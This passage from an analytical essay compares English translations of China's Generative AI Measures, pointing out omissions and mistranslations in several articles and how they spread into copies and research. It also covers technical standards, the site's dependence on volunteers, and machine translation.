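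Article 4(1) lists content that generative AI must not produce, from incitement to subversion to false and harmful information. In Chinese, the words 不得生成 ("must not generate") introduce the list. AGORA's copy of the site's translation has the list but omits this verb, which Lexis China's version includes. After an instruction to uphold the Core Socialist Values, AGORA's copy has a semicolon and then "content that is prohibited by laws and administrative regulations such as". Most readers will guess that the content is banned, but they cannot tell whether the article forbids generating it, storing it or passing it on.

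The verb was probably missing from the site's own translation. According to AGORA, its copies may lack footnotes, tables and translators' notes, but omitting those would not remove a verb from the middle of a sentence. AGORA's copy also matches Longterm Wiki's word for word in Articles 1 to 3, including the typo. This is not proof, because Longterm Wiki's copy ends just before the item with the missing verb. The PDF that the Australian National University downloaded on 28 July 2023 preserves the site's wording on that date, so it is a starting point for checking.

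Digital Policy Alert's version of the same item is fluent but changes the rule. In Chinese, the list ends with a phrase that limits it to content "prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". China Law Translate keeps this limit, though its sentence is broken. Digital Policy Alert leaves the phrase out, so its version bans false and harmful information outright. If a chatbot gave a user damaging but lawful misinformation, the provider could argue under the Chinese text that no law prohibits the content, but a reader of Digital Policy Alert's translation would not know that this argument exists.

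Another error in Article 4(1) appears in both the site's version and Lexis China's, which refer to "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system". The Chinese term 国家政权 means state power, the government's hold on the country, while "sovereignty" suggests independence from other countries. "Inciting subversion of state power" is also the usual English name of a crime in Chinese law, so "sovereignty" obscures the link to that crime. Two translators could have made the same choice separately, but twelve identical words suggest that one may have seen the other's work. If so, comparing the two versions is less likely to reveal errors than comparing independent translations.

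The site translates Article 2 better than Lexis China and Digital Policy Alert do. The article limits the measures to services for the public 境内, literally "within the borders", which the other two translate as "within the territory of the People's Republic of China". Their wording is close to the Chinese but easy to misread, because Beijing regards Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as its territory. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains in a footnote to its translation of a draft AI law by Chinese scholars that China considers these places part of China, but not "within the PRC" in the sense of 境内. The Library of Congress also took the term in Article 2 to mean mainland China.

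The site's "[mainland]" therefore gives the legal meaning. The measures do not cover a company that offers a chatbot only to people in Hong Kong, though someone reading "territory" might think they do. If the same company serves mainland users, it counts as a provider from outside the mainland under Article 20, and the authorities can take technical measures against it.

The later articles contain further differences.

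| Article | Chinese text | China Law Translate | Digital Policy Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sets duties for providers when they annotate data | Sets these duties for "manual tagging" | Agrees with the Chinese |
| 11, second paragraph | Providers must deal with requests to see, correct or delete personal information | Agrees with the Chinese | Missing |
| 14, second paragraph | Providers must act against users who break the law, keep records and report them | Agrees with the Chinese | Missing |
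| 19 | Providers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data | Has "models" instead of "scale" | Agrees with the Chinese |
| 20 | Covers services from outside the mainland that are offered inside it | Leaves out "offered inside it" | Limits the article to services for the public |

The site's mistakes in Articles 8 and 19 could change what a company does. In Article 8, the phrase "manual tagging" might lead a developer that annotates its data with software to conclude that it need not write annotation rules or check the quality of the results. The Chinese has no word for "manual" there, but the draft referred to manual annotation, so the word may be left over from the site's translation of the draft. The mistake in Article 19 might lead a company preparing for an inspection to describe its models and leave out how much data it used. That mistake probably arose because 规模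 ("scale") shares a character with 模型 ("model").

The omission in Article 20 matters less because Article 2 already limits the measures to services for the mainland public. Without that limit, the site's version would let Chinese authorities act against a foreign service that nobody in China uses. Digital Policy Alert's gaps are more serious because readers can't tell that two whole duties are missing.

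Professional publishers also make mistakes. Sidley's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), an English version on an international law firm's website, describes the measures as "formulated by laws and administrative regulations", but in the Chinese text the regulators formulated them on the basis of those laws. These examples all come from one document, so they can't be used to estimate the site's error rate, but they show that Daum's claim to match the paid services was reasonable for some passages and wrong for others.

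### How errors travel in copies

The mistake in Article 19 seems to have reached at least one research paper. Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example*, argues that the Generative AI Measures fail to distinguish companies that build foundation models from companies that put those models into products. Pi points out that a business that connects its app to someone else's model is a "provider" under the measures and has to prevent discrimination in the choice of training data, even though it cannot see that data.

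The paper quotes Article 19 as covering "sources, models, types, tagging rules, algorithm mechanisms". This matches the site's wording exactly, including the mistaken use of "models" where the Chinese refers to the amount of data. Pi's references give only the Chinese text for the final measures, but the quoted words almost certainly come from the site or a copy of it. Pi's main argument does not depend on them, because it rests on the single term "provider". However, the paper is about who controls AI models, and the mistake makes Article 19 appear to let regulators ask about the models.

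If the site corrects "models", the paper and the university's PDF will not change, and AGORA's copy will change only if someone updates it. Some AGORA entries show how old their text is. The entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a copy of CSET's translation of the scholars' draft, has a notice that AGORA collected the text on 25 October 2024 and that it may have changed since. The entry for the Generative AI Measures has no collection date, so readers cannot tell which version of the site's page it copies.

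Copies can also omit explanations. CSET explained 境内 in a footnote, and AGORA's plain-text copies may omit footnotes. Without the note, readers of the scholars' draft have no reason to suspect that "within the PRC" excludes Hong Kong. China Law Translate's "[mainland]" remained after copying because it is part of the sentence.

### Technical standards and enforcement

Even a perfect translation of a rule can leave out most of what companies have to do. Legal 500's guide *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes three layers of AI rules: general laws, administrative measures and technical standards. The site's best-known AI translations are of administrative measures. The site has too few translators to cover everything, and Daum has emphasised public law, so a document's absence from the site is not evidence that it doesn't exist or doesn't matter.

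Standards have become more important with each set of AI rules. According to Singer and Sheehan, the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes drew on some existing standards but did not depend on them to achieve their main aims. The Generative AI Measures did depend on a standard, because they required companies to uphold the Core Socialist Values but gave no benchmark or test for doing so. TC260, the committee that writes cybersecurity standards for the CAC, supplied the tests several months later in a document on how to check training data and model output for illegal content.

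TC260 published that document on 29 February 2024, more than six months after the measures took effect, and CSET published an English translation on 4 April. The document lists over 30 specific risks. Some, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, are familiar in other countries, but the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system are particular to its censored internet. A developer with only the measures would know that some output was forbidden but not how to test for it.

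A national standard later replaced much of this guidance with fuller requirements. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the final version, notes that the standard adds much more detail than an earlier draft. For example, developers should have procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless they have explicit permission. This partly answers lawyers' question in 2023 about what the training data duty required in practice. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

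The labelling rules and the standard that sets out the technical details of the labels took effect together on 1 September 2025. A developer can learn from the site's translation of the rules which content needs a label and where the label goes, but would also need the standard to build a labelling system that complies.

Standards may even settle which products a rule covers. The December 2025 draft on anthropomorphic AI applied to services that engage in "emotional interaction" with users, which could describe almost any chatbot. Singer and Sheehan report that TC260 had already asked for submissions for a standard, and that Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, had proposed testing whether the system can actively recognise emotions, whether what it recognises affects its answers, and whether it replies in a structured empathetic style. A conversation that met two of the three criteria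 would count as emotional interaction. This was one member's proposal, but it shows that applying an easily translated phrase can require a technical document.

Translators cannot always fill these gaps, because some standards are hard to obtain even in Chinese. China finalised a standard on the safety of generative AI training data in April 2025. When CSET published its translation of the draft, it had still not seen a public copy of the full final version.

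Rules and standards also don't show what officials enforce. Article 10 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers to take effective measures against minors' overreliance on or addiction to their services. The site translates this correctly, and a reader would reasonably assume that officials enforce it. Singer and Sheehan write that the call to combat addiction came with no details and no follow-up enforcement. They also see a three-year trend towards simpler compliance, meant to protect Chinese companies' competitiveness. Legal 500 reports that the authorities have shifted their attention from writing rules to active supervision. Both accounts can be true, since regulators can make filing easier and still inspect more often, but neither change is visible in the text of the measures, which stayed the same throughout.

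### Funding and dependence on one person

In a 2015 interview with China Law & Policy, Daum said that volunteers contributed translations to the site, which was free to read. He did not mention a budget, grants or financial donors. He was a senior research fellow at Yale's China law centre in Beijing, but he did not say whether Yale supported the site, and his post is not evidence that the university paid for it.

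Daum said he relied on volunteers because translation is expensive, and an organisation that hires a translator usually also needs expert staff to review the result. Working together avoided much of that cost, but the saving depends on people continuing to contribute, and by 2022 few volunteers had stayed. With fewer volunteers, the site depends more on Daum to choose documents, translate them and find his own mistakes, which are the hardest kind for a translator to see.

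Subscription services have a different weakness, which is limited access. China Law & Practice, which published Mok's translation of the Generative AI Measures, offers subscribers more than 3,000 documents. Anyone can see the title, issuing bodies and dates in both languages, but only subscribers can read the articles, so other people cannot use the text or check a quotation from it. The income gives the publisher a reason to keep translating, and paying customers have a reason to complain about errors. CSET and DigiChina avoid the paywall by publishing through university centres, and they have several translators, so they can continue if one leaves.

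If Daum stopped working on the site, the existing translations would survive at least in copies, but the site would lack new rules and amendments. Many of the free projects in the Law Library of Congress's 2012 survey had already stalled in this way. An abandoned translation also becomes less reliable over time, since a reader may not realise that the Chinese law has changed.

### Machine translation

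Readers no longer have to wait for a human translator. When the CAC published its draft rules on anthropomorphic AI in December 2025, the technology news site Gizmodo translated them with Google's Gemini and reported on the result. It noted that Gemini and the news agency Bloomberg had both translated one phrase as "core socialist values". That phrase is a fixed slogan with a standard English equivalent, so the agreement is weak evidence of how well Gemini handled the conditions and exceptions in the rules. But a machine translation can be enough for a news story about what a draft proposes, and speed was once one of the main reasons to look for a specialist site.

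Machine translation also makes the site easier to check. Its pages link to the Chinese source, so a reader who knows no Chinese can have a program translate an article and compare the two versions. If the program's version had "scale" in Article 19 or "must not generate" in Article 4, the reader would at least know that something needed checking. This could make Daum's idea of having readers correct the translations more practical than it was in 2015, when only someone who could read legal Chinese could find such errors.

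Article 2 shows what this kind of check can miss. Lexis China and Digital Policy Alert both translated 境内 as "within the territory". If a program did the same, its literal translation would be defensible, but the reader still might not know that the term excludes Hong Kong. A program can explain the term if asked, but the reader first has to suspect that an ordinary-looking phrase has a special legal meaning. The site indicates that meaning with a bracketed word in its translation, so readers don't have to ask.

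A published translation also gives people a common text to cite and dispute. Two researchers who each use a chatbot may argue over different English wordings of the same article, with no page where a third person can correct either one. For a small team, the greater benefit of machine translation may be in producing drafts, since correcting one can take less time than translating from scratch. Someone who knows both legal systems would still have to check the draft, and Daum said in 2022 that such people were scarce.
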